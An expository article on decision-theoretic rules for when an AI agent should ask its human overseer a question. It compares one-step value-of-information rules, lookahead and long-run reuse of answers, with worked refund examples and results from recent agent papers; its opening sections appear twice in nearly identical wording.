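# Myopic and long-run value of asking a human overseer

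## What does a one-step calculation count when an agent decides whether to ask?

An AI agent that works on a person's behalf keeps running into questions that only that person can settle, such as whether a late refund request deserves an exception or which of two flights to book. The person whose answers the agent should follow is its *overseer*, also called a mentor, expert, user or operator in papers on the subject. A capable agent can often predict the overseer's answer from past exchanges or from what it knows about people generally. In each case, it can either act on its prediction or send a *query*, a request for a real answer, and act on the reply. The main downside of a query is that it takes the overseer's time and attention, while acting on the prediction has a downside only if the prediction is wrong.

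The standard method, which comes from decision theory, is for the agent to estimate the *value of information*, the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. The agent asks the overseer when that value exceeds the query cost. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) developed the statistical methods in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* with business problems in mind, and Ronald Howard's article "Information Value Theory" followed in 1966.

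### What an answer is worth to one decision

The notation here follows Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, who apply the calculation to agents built on large language models (LLMs). Let $\theta$ stand for whatever the agent does not know about what the overseer wants. The agent has a belief $b(\theta)$, a probability for each possibility, and together with a forecast of how the overseer would reply under each possibility this makes up its *overseer model*. Let $U(\theta, a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ when $\theta$ is true. An agent that acts now picks the action with the highest expected value:

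$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,U(\theta, a)$$

If it sends query $q$ and gets answer $y$, it revises its belief to $b_y$ and picks the best action under that. It does not know the answer in advance, so it averages over the answers it might get, each weighted by its probability. The value of information is the difference between the two situations:

$$\mathrm{VoI}(q) = \sum_y p(y \mid q, b)\,V(b_y) \;-\; V(b)$$

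The *one-step rule* is to ask only if $\mathrm{VoI}(q)$ is greater than the query cost $c$. People also call it myopic, or greedy.

Suppose a customer wants a refund after the deadline, and the agent puts 80% on the overseer wanting to approve it. Doing what the overseer wants is worth 1 and doing the opposite is worth 0. If the agent acts now, it should approve the refund, for an expected value of 0.8. With a reliable answer from the overseer, it would always choose correctly, for a value of 1. The query is therefore worth 0.2, so the agent should ask if the burden of asking is 0.1 but not if it is 0.3. If the refund were ten times as important, the agent would be just as unsure, but the query would be worth 2 and the agent should ask in both cases. A rule such as "ask when less than 90% sure" doesn't account for this difference in stakes because it depends only on the agent's uncertainty.

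Lecture notes from Linköping University define the net gain of sampling as the value of the sample minus its cost, and stress that the two must be in the same unit. The formula doesn't supply the conversion, so somebody has to decide how much refund accuracy a minute of the overseer's day is worth.

The figure of 0.2 also depends on the answer always being right. Decision theorists call such an answer *perfect information* and imagine a clairvoyant providing it. In Howard's example, a firm bids for a contract without knowing what its rivals will bid. In the walk-through at cur.at, the firm's best bid without that knowledge is about 966, for an expected profit of about 422. The value of perfect information is the extra profit the firm could expect if a spy revealed the bid it has to beat. No source of information about the rivals' bids could be worth more than that.

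Real sources make mistakes, and the information they provide is called *sample information*. *ECE 307*, a University of Illinois course on engineering decisions, gives the example of an economist who predicts "up" 80% of the time when the market goes up, but also 15% of the time when it stays flat. The decision-maker uses Bayes' theorem with this track record to calculate the probability of each market state given the forecast.

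The same thing happens with a hurried overseer. If the reply to the refund query matches what the overseer would want on reflection only 90% of the time, the value of asking drops from 0.2 to 0.1. At 75% reliability it drops to zero. The reply is still evidence, but even after a "no" the agent should give approval a 57% chance of being right, so it would approve whatever it heard. In this example, asking has no value if the reply is less than 80% reliable.

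Asking helps the present decision only if some possible answer would change what the agent does. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) give a short proof that the expected gain is exactly zero if the agent would act the same way whatever the answer. They also show that if the agent picks the best action from the same set before and after the answer, the information can't lower its expected reward by its own estimate, before subtracting any penalty for asking. The proof assumes that the agent's forecast of the answers is correct, so an agent with a bad model of the overseer can incur that penalty for queries that don't help it.

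Nor is an answer valuable just because it is surprising, or because money hangs on it. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, built a benchmark of 43 planning tasks in which a solver works out how much each missing fact matters to the plan. In one task an agent must choose a candy blend while its price records are out of date. The best achievable profit is $2,800. Had the price of glucose syrup stayed as recorded, it would have been $3,250. That is a real loss, but the best blend is the same at either price, so there is no point in asking. The price of maltose does change the blend, and a question about it is worth something. (Their measure is a worst-case loss and not an expected one, but it comes out at zero for the same reason.)

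### Two things the word "myopic" covers

In the refund example, the overseer's "no" may be perfect information about this refund, but it is also evidence of how the overseer thinks about late refunds, and more of them will come. The formula omits the answer's value for those later refunds because it ends when the agent acts on the present case.

The formula's second omission is follow-up queries. It values each query as though it were the last, because $V(b_y)$ is the value of acting immediately on the updated belief. But the agent might want to follow up ("would it matter if she had been a customer for ten years?"), and sometimes an opening question is worth asking mainly because of the follow-up it makes possible.

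Writers use "myopic" for both omissions, often without saying which. They are separate, because a rule can correct either one and leave the other alone:

| | Values the next query as if it were the last | Plans for further queries |
|---|---|---|
| **Counts the present decision only** | The one-step rule | Lookahead over several questions about one case |
| **Counts present and later decisions** | The one-step gain plus the gain from reusing the answer later | The full long-run value |

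Sengupta (2026), in *Depth or Description?*, is a clear example of the top right cell. The agent there must predict a hidden label, say whether some trading activity deserves an alert, and can buy answers to questions at cost $c$ each before it commits. Write $T(h)$ for the value of acting now, given the history $h$ of answers so far. Lookahead of depth $d$ then has a recursive definition:

$$V_0(h) = T(h), \qquad V_d(h) = \max\Big\{T(h),\; \max_j \Big[-c + \sum_o p(o \mid h, j)\,V_{d-1}(h, j, o)\Big]\Big\}$$

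At each level the agent either stops or pays for question $j$, sees answer $o$, and continues with one fewer level left. Depth one is the one-step rule. A deeper search can account for the value of combinations of answers, but it grows roughly as $(n|O|)^k$ for $n$ questions with $|O|$ possible answers and depth $k$. With twenty yes/no questions, that means about 40 branches at depth one and 64,000 at depth three. A search of any depth stays in the top row of the table, because the payoff is for one prediction about one case and doesn't include any later use of what the agent learned about its source of answers.

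An agent can also ask more questions than its lookahead covers. Sengupta's agent searches again after every answer, so with a lookahead of two and a budget of four it can still ask four questions. A pure one-step agent can do the same, because it values each question as if it were the last and, after getting the answer, can find that another is worth asking. A long series of questions is therefore not evidence that the agent planned to ask that many.

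The bottom left cell would hold an agent that multiplies the gain on this refund by the number of similar refunds it expects, while assuming that it will never query the overseer about them again. The usual model for the bottom right cell is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard mathematical description of acting over time on incomplete information. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that take the initiative, frames the whole problem this way. At every step the agent stays silent, asks, assists or acts. The reward includes a term for the user's long-term benefit, and a discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the weight of effects $t$ steps ahead to $\gamma^t$. A solution would value an answer by its effect on everything that follows. The survey offers the model as an "analytical language" and does not assume that existing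 systems solve it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues say that exact planning of this kind is intractable and that existing approximate solvers do not work when the goals and messages are in ordinary language, so they, like others, use a one-step calculation.

### One-step rules in current agents

In the framework Dong and colleagues published in January 2026, the agent starts with a list of things the user might want and prompts an LLM to assign each a probability. It also takes a small set of candidate questions, all yes/no or multiple choice so that the possible answers are finite. For each possible answer to each question, the LLM estimates how likely the user would be to give that answer if they wanted a given item on the list. The agent then adds the imagined question and answer to the conversation and has the LLM assign the probabilities again. It uses these estimates to compute the value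 of each question, then subtracts the cost of asking. If the best question has a positive net value, the agent asks it, waits for the user's actual reply and repeats the process. Otherwise it acts.

They tested the one-step agent on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping, against agents that ask a fixed number of questions or ask until their confidence passes a threshold. Without tuning, it matched or beat the best of these baselines in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they had tuned the baselines separately for each condition. Part of the advantage comes from the sensitivity to stakes described above. With the same penalty of 0.05 per question, but a correct diagnosis worth 10 and a correct animal worth 1, the one-step agent kept asking about the patient for several rounds after the confidence-based agent had stopped.

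The results across different query costs are more mixed. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on the guessing and diagnosis games, the one-step agent led by 1.36 points at a cost of 0.05 but trailed the best baseline by 0.90 at a cost of 0.10. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. A one-step agent with an accurate overseer model should do at least as well on average as one that never asks, because it asks only when it expects the answer to be worth more than the query cost. The model's probabilities therefore probably made questions look more useful than they were. Its stated probabilities were less well calibrated on diagnosis than on animals. A one-step rule can thus ask too many questions as well as too few, for reasons unrelated to its short horizon.

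The other system is REVOIR, short for Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues released in September 2026. Take one of the questions they discuss: who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*? There are several versions of the film, and the user has one in mind. REVOIR first has an LLM propose up to five readings of the question and score each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation so far. The normalised scores are its belief. Next it drafts five clarifying questions. For each of these, and for each reading, it simulates the reply of a user who meant that reading, updates the belief, drafts the answer it would then give and scores that answer against the possible readings. The average, minus the cost of writing and reading the messages, is the value of asking:

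$$V^{\text{ask}} = \mathbb{E}\big[V^{\text{act}}(b') - C(\text{answer}) - C(\text{question})\big]$$

Here $b'$ is the belief after the simulated reply, and $V^{\text{act}}$ is the value of acting on a belief, including any expected gain from a later correction if the setting allows one. In REVOIR, the agent asks when $V^{\text{ask}}$ is greater than $V^{\text{act}}$ under its present belief. REVOIR uses "value of information" for the whole value after the answer, while Dong and colleagues use it for the improvement over acting without asking, but the comparison is the same.

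REVOIR's main results come from ADAPT, a simulated household where an agent cooks breakfast for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the share of those preferences that the final state satisfies. REVOIR's best version scored 58.8% for users whose profiles were among the examples in its prompt and 56.0% for new users, asking about two questions per task. A policy from earlier work, fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, scored 44.1% and 42.9% respectively, with nearly ten questions per task. An agent that had to ask at every step used 22 questions and scored about 52%.

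Comparing the variants in the paper's breakdown, I think the decision rule accounts for less of this than the headline suggests.

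## What does a one-step calculation count when an agent decides whether to ask?

An AI agent that works on a person's behalf repeatedly faces questions that only that person can settle, such as whether a late refund request deserves an exception or which of two flights to book. The person whose answers the agent should follow is its *overseer*, also called a mentor, expert, user or operator in papers on the subject. A capable agent can often predict the overseer's answer from past exchanges or from general knowledge about people. In each case, it can act on its prediction, or it can send a *query*, a request for a real answer, and act on the reply. The main drawback of a query is that it takes the overseer's time and attention. Acting on the prediction has no drawback unless the prediction is wrong.

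Decision theory provides the standard way to decide whether to ask. The agent estimates the *value of information*, which is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it, and asks the overseer if that value exceeds the query cost. Raiffa and Schlaifer developed the statistical methods in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) with business problems in mind, and Ronald Howard's article "Information Value Theory" followed in 1966.

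### What an answer is worth to one decision

The notation here follows Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, who apply the calculation to agents that run on large language models (LLMs). Let $\theta$ stand for whatever the agent does not know about what the overseer wants. The agent has a belief $b(\theta)$, a probability for each possibility. Together with a forecast of how the overseer would reply under each possibility, this makes up its *overseer model*. Let $U(\theta, a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ when $\theta$ is true. An agent that acts now picks the action with the highest expected value:

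$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,U(\theta, a)$$

If it sends query $q$ and gets answer $y$, it revises its belief to $b_y$ and picks the best action under that. It does not know the answer in advance, so it averages over the answers it might get, weighting each by its probability. The value of information is the difference between the two situations:

$$\mathrm{VoI}(q) = \sum_y p(y \mid q, b)\,V(b_y) \;-\; V(b)$$

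The *one-step rule* is to ask only if $\mathrm{VoI}(q)$ is greater than the query cost $c$. People also call it myopic, or greedy.

Suppose a customer wants a refund after the deadline, and the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that the overseer wants to approve it. Doing what the overseer wants is worth 1, and doing the opposite is worth 0. If the agent acts now, its best choice is to approve the refund, which has an expected value of 0.8. With a reliable answer from the overseer, it would always choose correctly and get 1, so the answer adds 0.2. The agent should therefore ask if asking subtracts 0.1, but not if it subtracts 0.3. If the refund mattered ten times as much, the answer would add 2, and the agent should ask in both cases, even though it is exactly as unsure as before. A rule such as "ask when less than 90% sure" would not reflect this change because it depends on the uncertainty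 and not on the stakes.

Lecture notes from Linköping University define the net gain of sampling as the value of the sample minus its cost, and stress that the two must be in the same unit. Somebody has to decide how much refund accuracy a minute of the overseer's day is worth, because the formula doesn't supply that number.

The figure of 0.2 also assumes that the answer is always right. Decision theorists call this *perfect information* and imagine a clairvoyant who provides it. In Howard's example, a firm bids for a contract without knowing what its rivals will bid. On the figures in the walk-through at cur.at, the firm's best bid without that knowledge is about 966, for an expected profit of about 422. The most that any information about the rivals' bids could be worth is the extra profit the firm could expect if it knew the bid it had to beat.

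Real sources make mistakes, and the information they provide is called *sample information*. The University of Illinois' *ECE 307*, a course on engineering decisions, gives the example of an economist who predicts "up" 80% of the time when the market goes up and 15% of the time when it stays flat. The decision-maker needs the probability of each market state given the forecast, which can be calculated from that track record using Bayes' theorem.

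The same thing happens with a hurried overseer. Suppose the reply to the refund query matches what the overseer would want on reflection only 90% of the time. The value of asking then drops from 0.2 to 0.1. At 75% reliability it drops to zero, because the agent would approve whatever it heard. A "no" would still be evidence, but it would only lower the probability that approval is right to 57%. In this example, any reply less than 80% reliable has no value to the agent.

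Asking has value for the present decision only if some possible answer would change what the agent does. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) briefly proves that if the agent picks the best action from the same set before and after the answer, the answer can't lower the reward it expects, before subtracting any penalty for asking. The expected gain is zero if the agent would act the same way whatever the answer. The proof assumes that the agent's forecast of the answers is correct, so an agent with a bad model of its overseer can incur the penalty for questions that don't help it.

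Nor is an answer valuable just because money hangs on it. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, built a benchmark of 43 planning tasks in which a solver works out how much each missing fact matters to the plan. In one task an agent must choose a candy blend while its price records are out of date. The best achievable profit is $2,800. Had the price of glucose syrup still matched the records, it would have been $3,250. That is a real loss, but the best blend is the same at either price, so there is no point in asking. The price of maltose does change the blend, and a question about it is worth something. (Their measure is a worst-case loss and not an expected one, but it comes out at zero for the same reason.)

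### Two things the word "myopic" covers

In the refund example, the overseer's "no" may be perfect information about this refund, but it is also a sample of how the overseer thinks about late refunds, and more of those will come. The formula leaves out the answer's value for later refunds because it ends when the agent acts on the present case.

The one-step calculation also leaves out later queries, because the term $V(b_y)$ is the value of acting immediately on the updated belief. The agent might want to follow up ("would it matter if she had been a customer for ten years?"), and sometimes a first question is worth asking mainly because of the follow-up it makes possible.

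Writers use "myopic" for both omissions, often without saying which. They are separate, because a rule can correct either one and leave the other alone:

| | Values the next query as if it were the last | Plans for further queries |
|---|---|---|
| **Counts the present decision only** | The one-step rule | Lookahead over several questions about one case |
| **Counts present and later decisions** | The one-step gain plus the gain from reusing the answer later | The full long-run value |

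Sengupta (2026), in *Depth or Description?*, is a clear example of the top right cell. The agent there must predict a hidden label, say whether some trading activity deserves an alert, and can buy answers to questions at cost $c$ each before it commits. Write $T(h)$ for the value of acting now, given the history $h$ of answers so far. Lookahead of depth $d$ then has a recursive definition:

$$V_0(h) = T(h), \qquad V_d(h) = \max\Big\{T(h),\; \max_j \Big[-c + \sum_o p(o \mid h, j)\,V_{d-1}(h, j, o)\Big]\Big\}$$

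At each level of the search, the agent either stops or pays for question $j$, sees answer $o$, and continues with one fewer level left. Depth one is the one-step rule. A deeper search lets the agent see the value of combinations of answers, but the search grows roughly as $(n|O|)^k$ for $n$ questions with $|O|$ possible answers and depth $k$. With twenty yes/no questions, that means about 40 branches at depth one and 64,000 at depth three. Search at any depth belongs in the top row of the table because it counts only the payoff from one prediction about one case, and gives no later value to anything else the agent learns.

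An agent can also ask more questions than its lookahead covers, so a long series of questions isn't evidence that the agent planned them. Sengupta's agent searches again after every answer, so with a lookahead of two and a budget of four it can ask four questions. A pure one-step agent can also ask four, because it values each question as if it were the last but may find, after each answer, that another is worth asking.

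The bottom left cell would hold an agent that multiplies the gain on this refund by the number of similar refunds it expects, while assuming that it will never query the overseer about them again. The usual model for the bottom right cell is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard mathematical description of acting over time on incomplete information. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) use it in *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of agents that take the initiative. At every step the agent stays silent, asks, assists or acts. The reward includes a term for the user's long-term benefit, and a discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the weight of effects $t$ steps ahead to $\gamma^t$. A solution to that problem would value an answer by everything that follows from it. The survey offers the model as an "analytical language" and does not assume that existing systems solve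 it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues calculate only one step ahead, because they consider exact planning of this kind intractable and say that existing solvers do not work when goals and messages are in ordinary language.

### One-step rules in current agents

In the framework Dong and colleagues published in January 2026, the agent starts with a list of things the user might want and prompts an LLM to put a probability on each. It also takes a small set of candidate questions, all yes/no or multiple choice so that the possible answers are finite. For each question and possible answer, the LLM estimates how likely that answer would be if the user wanted a given item on the list. The agent then adds the imagined exchange to the conversation and has the LLM estimate the probabilities of the items again. It uses these numbers to compute the value of each question, then subtracts a penalty for asking.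 If the best question's net value is positive, the agent asks it, waits for the real reply and starts over. Otherwise it acts.

They tested the one-step agent on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping, against agents that ask a fixed number of questions or ask until their confidence passes a threshold. It matched or beat the best of these in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they were hand-tuned and it was not. Part of its advantage comes from the sensitivity to stakes shown in the refund example. With the same penalty of 0.05 per question, a correct diagnosis worth 10 and a correct animal guess worth 1, the one-step agent kept asking about the patient for several rounds after the confidence-based agent had stopped.

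Results across query costs are more mixed. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on the guessing and diagnosis games, the one-step agent led by 1.36 points at a cost of 0.05 but trailed the best baseline by 0.90 at a cost of 0.10. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. A one-step agent with an accurate overseer model should do at least as well on average as one that never asks, because it asks only when it expects the benefit to exceed the query cost. So the agent probably asked too much because the model's probabilities made questions look more useful than they were, not because it looked only one step ahead. In the paper's tests, the stated probabilities did match reality less well on diagnosis than on animals.

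The other system is REVOIR, short for Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues released in September 2026. Take one of the questions they discuss: who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*? There are several versions of the film, and the user has one in mind. REVOIR first has an LLM propose up to five readings of the question and score each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation so far. The normalised scores are its belief. Next it drafts five clarifying questions. For each of these, and for each reading, it simulates the reply of a user who meant that reading, updates the belief, drafts the answer it would then give and scores that answer against the possible readings. The average, minus the cost of writing and reading the messages, is the value of asking:

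$$V^{\text{ask}} = \mathbb{E}\big[V^{\text{act}}(b') - C(\text{answer}) - C(\text{question})\big]$$

Here $b'$ is the belief after the simulated reply, and $V^{\text{act}}$ is the value of acting on a belief, including anything the agent could gain from a later correction if the setting allows one. REVOIR compares $V^{\text{ask}}$ with $V^{\text{act}}$ under the agent's current belief to see whether $V^{\text{ask}}$ is greater. It uses "value of information" for the whole value after the answer, while Dong and colleagues use the term for the improvement, but the comparison is the same.

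The main results come from ADAPT, a simulated household where an agent cooks breakfast for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the share of those preferences that the final state satisfies. REVOIR's best version scored 58.8% for users whose profiles were among the examples in its prompt and 56.0% for new users, and it asked about two questions per task. A policy that earlier researchers had fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions scored 44.1% and 42.9%, and asked nearly ten. A baseline that always asks scored about 52% and asked 22.

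The decision rule accounts for less of these results than it seems to. Without example profiles in the prompt, REVOIR scored 51.5% on the first group of users when it tracked each preference separately, and 35.0% when it tracked complete preference profiles. Both versions used the same rule and asked roughly two questions, but they modeled the overseer differently.

This experiment also set a very small penalty for each query, 0.0005 on a scale where satisfying every preference is worth 1. A question was therefore worth asking if it raised the expected score by more than 0.05 percentage points. REVOIR still stopped after two questions. It had room to improve, since a planner that knew the true preferences scored 65.5%. It is hard to tell whether more questions would have helped, because the baseline that always asks did worse with 22, and an agent can know a preference and still fail to satisfy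 it when making breakfast.

Agents without an explicit calculation behaved differently. The authors ran GPT-5.4-mini in a ReAct loop, where the model alternates written reasoning with actions, on a set of ambiguous factual questions like the one about Santa. They tested five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" setting, the model asked very few questions, and its answers improved little and unevenly. The authors think the extra reasoning goes into better answering the question as it stands, not into whether to check what the user meant. Asking less is not always a mistake on this test, because the scoring did not penalise length. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite beat every interactive method by covering several readings in one long answer.

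The planning benchmark from Tang and colleagues is better evidence that ordinary agents do not weigh whether an answer would change their plan. Four frontier models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that would change the best plan, and 32–41% of similar-sounding facts that would not. The same study is also a reason to be cautious about REVOIR's numbers, which come from simulated users. After a wrong plan, real people left the correcting fact out of 43% of their replies, compared with 7% for an off-the-shelf simulated user. An agent that assumes its overseer will be cooperative will tend to overvalue its queries.

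Both systems count an answer's value only within one conversation. In the flight task of Dong and colleagues, the agent sees five rounds of a user's past choices and predicts one more, and then the task ends. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call their estimate "tractable but myopic" and want efficient estimates over several steps. Their model's game ends with the conversation, so multi-step estimates would move REVOIR to the right in the table but not down. A user who wants non-dairy milk today will probably want it at tomorrow's breakfast too, but REVOIR values the question that would reveal this only by its effect on today's breakfast.

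## How much is an answer worth through later decisions?

Suppose an agent handles refunds for a shop and keeps getting requests from customers who have the receipt but are a few days late. The overseer either approves of paying all of these refunds or approves of none. Paying a refund is worth +1 if the overseer approves and −5 if not, and declining is worth 0. The agent puts the probability of approval at 0.9. Each query to the overseer subtracts 1 from the agent's total. Nobody reviews the payments afterwards, so the agent can learn the overseer's view only by asking.

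If the agent pays without asking, it expects $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-5) = 0.4$ per request. If it knew the overseer's view, it would pay only with approval and would expect $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$. Knowing is therefore worth 0.5 on one request. That is half the query cost, so a one-step agent does not ask. The picture changes once several requests depend on the same answer:

| Number of requests | Pay every time without asking | Ask once, at the first request |
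|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 8 | 17 |

The one-step agent gets 8 over twenty requests because it repeats the same calculation for each one. It learns nothing from paying a refund, so its belief never changes, and each time it correctly concludes that the query costs more than the agent could gain from the answer on that refund alone.

In nine deployments out of ten, the query looks wasted, because the agent that asks ends with 19 and the agent that never asks ends with 20. In the tenth, the agent that never asks pays twenty refunds that the overseer did not want and ends at −100, while the agent that asks loses only the query cost.

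With these stakes, a one-step agent would not ask at any level of uncertainty. The gain from knowing the answer peaks at only 0.83, when the approval probability is 5/6 and paying and declining look equally good. An agent that counts all twenty requests should ask whenever the probability is between 5% and 99%. It should ask immediately, because it gives up 0.5 for each request it handles before asking. By the nineteenth request only two are left, and a query can at best break even.

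### The break-even rule

Write $g$ for the gain per use, $c$ for the query cost and $N$ for the number of decisions that will use the answer, including the present one. Asking once beats never asking when $Ng > c$, that is, when

$$N > \frac{c}{g}$$

In the refund example $c/g$ is 2, so the agent needs at least three requests. An agent rarely knows $N$ in advance, but if every use brings the same gain $g$, it can replace $N$ with the expected number of uses, because the expected total gain is $g$ times that number.

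The inequality is equivalent to $g > c/N$, the one-step rule with the query cost divided by the number of uses. Over twenty requests, the query cost is 0.05 per request. A designer could keep an agent's one-step code and change only the query cost, from $c$ to $c/N$.

$N$ covers only decisions that the agent would otherwise make without the answer. If a complaint would reveal the overseer's view after the fifth request anyway, the query would improve only five decisions.

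Discounting shrinks the count. If a decision $t$ steps ahead has weight $\gamma^t$, the agent should replace $N$ with

$$1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{N-1} = \frac{1-\gamma^N}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, twenty requests count as much as 8.8 undiscounted ones, and an endless stream counts as only 10. The refund query is still clearly worth asking. If asking a question loses 1 and each use of the answer gains 0.05, asking would break even over twenty undiscounted uses, but never at this discount.

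A very similar multiplier appears in work on multi-armed bandits, where a learner repeatedly chooses among options and learns their payoffs only by trying them. *On the Identification and Mitigation of Weaknesses in the Knowledge Gradient Policy* (2016) examines the knowledge gradient rule, which scores an option by its estimated payoff plus a learning bonus. The bonus is the one-step gain from learning about the option, times a factor for the choices still to come. With $s$ choices left and no discounting, the factor is $s - 1$, and with an unlimited horizon it is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Both are one lower than the count for a query, because trying an option helps only with later choices, while an overseer's answer also helps with the present one.

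A discount can also represent the chance that an answer goes out of date. If the overseer has a 10% chance of changing policy before each new request, and the agent would notice the change, the agent can expect to use one answer at most ten times. An agent that would not notice is worse off, because it would keep acting confidently on an outdated answer.

Health economists do the same multiplication when they decide whether more research on a treatment is worth paying for. *Home Telemonitoring and a Diagnostic Algorithm in the Management of Heart Failure*, a Dutch study, multiplies the value of perfect information per patient by the number of patients over the five years for which a recommendation should hold, about 285,000 people with a discount of 4% a year. The result depends heavily on the period chosen. In *An economic evaluation of adaptive e-learning devices to promote weight loss*,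 the maximum value of a further trial was between £37 million and £170 million over ten years, but between £8 million and £36 million over two. Whoever deploys an agent must also choose a period, because the formula doesn't specify one.

### When later cases are only similar

Few later cases depend on exactly the same fact as the present one. Suppose that each later refund request has a probability $s$ of falling under the policy that the overseer's answer describes, and is otherwise a fresh case with the usual 0.9 chance of approval. After a "yes" the agent pays, as it would have done anyway. After a "no", the probability of approval on a later request drops to $0.9(1-s)$, and the agent declines if this is below 5/6. The answer's expected gain on each later request is then

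$$0.1 \times (5.4s - 0.4) = 0.54s - 0.04$$

This is 0.5 when $s$ is 1, 0.23 when $s$ is one half and 0.095 when $s$ is one quarter. The agent also gains 0.5 on the request it asked about, so asking is worthwhile with two later requests at perfect similarity, three at one half and six at one quarter. If $s$ is below about 7%, the answer has no value for later requests, however many there are, because even a "no" would not stop the agent from paying. Multiplying the agent's 0.5 gain by a thousand loosely related requests would therefore overstate the answer's value.

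*Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (Vats, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner for robots that accounts for similarity. In the physical test, a robot and a person pack objects from a conveyor into bins, and the person has preferences about how the robot should grasp each object and where the object should go. The robot can ask the person to teach it a skill, state a preference, or do the task themselves, and each request has its own cost.

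The planner, called COIL, treats this as a facility location problem. The classic version is about where to open warehouses, given a fixed cost for each one and a delivery cost to each customer that rises with distance. Here the tasks are the customers, and teaching the robot a skill is like opening a warehouse:

$$\min_{F'} \; \sum_{i \in F'} f_i + \sum_j \min_{i \in F'} c_{ij}$$

Interaction $i$ has a one-time cost $f_i$, and $c_{ij}$ is the cost of using what the robot learned there on task $j$. $c_{ij}$ rises as the tasks become less alike, because the robot is then less likely to carry out the skill safely. When the person does a task for the robot, that interaction serves only that task, like a warehouse with a single customer.

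Unlike the break-even rule, this formulation accounts for overlap between skills. If the robot learns a second skill close to the first, it will use the second for some later tasks and so use the first less. COIL therefore calculates the number of uses for each skill jointly with the choice of which skills to learn. For preferences, it uses a simpler rule. It averages the cost of the best plan over the possible replies, adds the cost of asking, and asks the question if the total is no higher than the cost of the best plan without it. This rule counts all the remaining tasks but ignores any further preference questions. COIL's total cost was 12–20% below that of the best competing method in simulation and 23% below it in the conveyor test. It planned with a list of upcoming tasks, which an assistant serving a person over months would not have.

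An agent can reuse an answer only if it stores the answer and retrieves it when needed. In *MULTISESSIONCOLLAB* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026), simulated users worked through twenty sessions with an agent and corrected it whenever it violated one of their preferences. When the agent ran on Llama-3.3-70B, a memory for preferences cut these corrections from 2.98 to 1.96 per session. With the smaller Qwen-2.5-7B, memory barely reduced the corrections, and the share of tasks solved fell by about one percentage point until the researchers trained the model to take better notes. In a three-session study with 19 people, participants said personalisation worked less well when the sessions mixed writing, mathematics and coding, and that a remembered preference had less effect than one they restated. An answer therefore probably helps less on its fifth use than on its first, even when the overseer's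 view has not changed.

### The value of probing

In the refund example, one answer settles one fact, but more often an answer is a data point that slightly improves the overseer model across many situations. *Principles of Lifelong Learning for Predictive User Modeling* (Kapoor and Horvitz, 2007) shows how to value such a query. It uses BusyBody, a Microsoft system that predicts from desktop activity, calendar entries and background sound whether a computer user is too busy to be interrupted. Another program uses the prediction to decide whether to deliver an alert at once or hold it back. BusyBody learns by showing a pop-up that asks whether the user is busy, and this "probe" is itself an interruption.

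They define the value of a probe as

$$\mathrm{VOP}_k = k \cdot (\mathrm{EVS}_{\text{new}} - \mathrm{EVS}) - C_{\text{probe}}$$

EVS is the expected value of the system per alert, compared with delivering every alert immediately. $\mathrm{EVS}_{\text{new}}$ is the same quantity after the user replies, and $k$ is the number of future alerts counted. The system probes when the result is at least zero. Dividing by $k$ gives the break-even rule again, which compares the gain per alert with the probe's cost per alert.

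$\mathrm{EVS}_{\text{new}}$ depends on the user's reply, so the system has to estimate it before asking. It retrains the predictive model as if the user had replied "busy" and recalculates the average value per alert over a collection of recorded situations. It then does the same for "not busy" and weights the two results by the current predicted probability of each reply. Similarity between situations needs no separate treatment, because the retrained model applies the new reply to situations like the one where the user gave it. The calculation assumes that future situations will resemble past ones. To allow for gradual change, Kapoor and Horvitz add a buffer of recent situations for which the user has given no reply.

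The user chooses $k$, for instance to make the system perform as well as possible over two weeks. A large $k$ makes the system probe a lot early on, while a small $k$ makes it probe rarely, if at all.

They tested the method on two weeks of recorded data from two Microsoft employees, a program manager and a developer. They set the penalty for delivering a non-urgent alert at 8 if the user was busy and 1 if not, and the penalty for holding it back at 4. A probe carried the same penalty as a delivered alert, 8 if the user was busy and 1 if not. They compared the method with one rule that probed at random half the time and another that probed whenever the model's probability of "busy" was between 0.3 and 0.7.

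| Rule | Probes, manager | Net utility, manager | Probes, developer | Net utility, developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of probing, with buffer | 6 | +100 | 3 | +66 |
| Value of probing, no buffer | 12 | +42 | 3 | +59 |
| Most uncertain | 88 | −371 | 24 | −79 |
| Random | 169 | −812 | 36 | −200 |

The manager's models were almost equally accurate under the first and third rules, at 67.9% and 66.7%. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 81 alerts, so the difference would be a single alert. The gap of 471 in utility therefore comes almost entirely from the 82 extra interruptions. Selecting probes by the long-run calculation did work better than selecting them at random, since the same numbers of random probes gave accuracies of only 59% for the manager and 50% for the developer.

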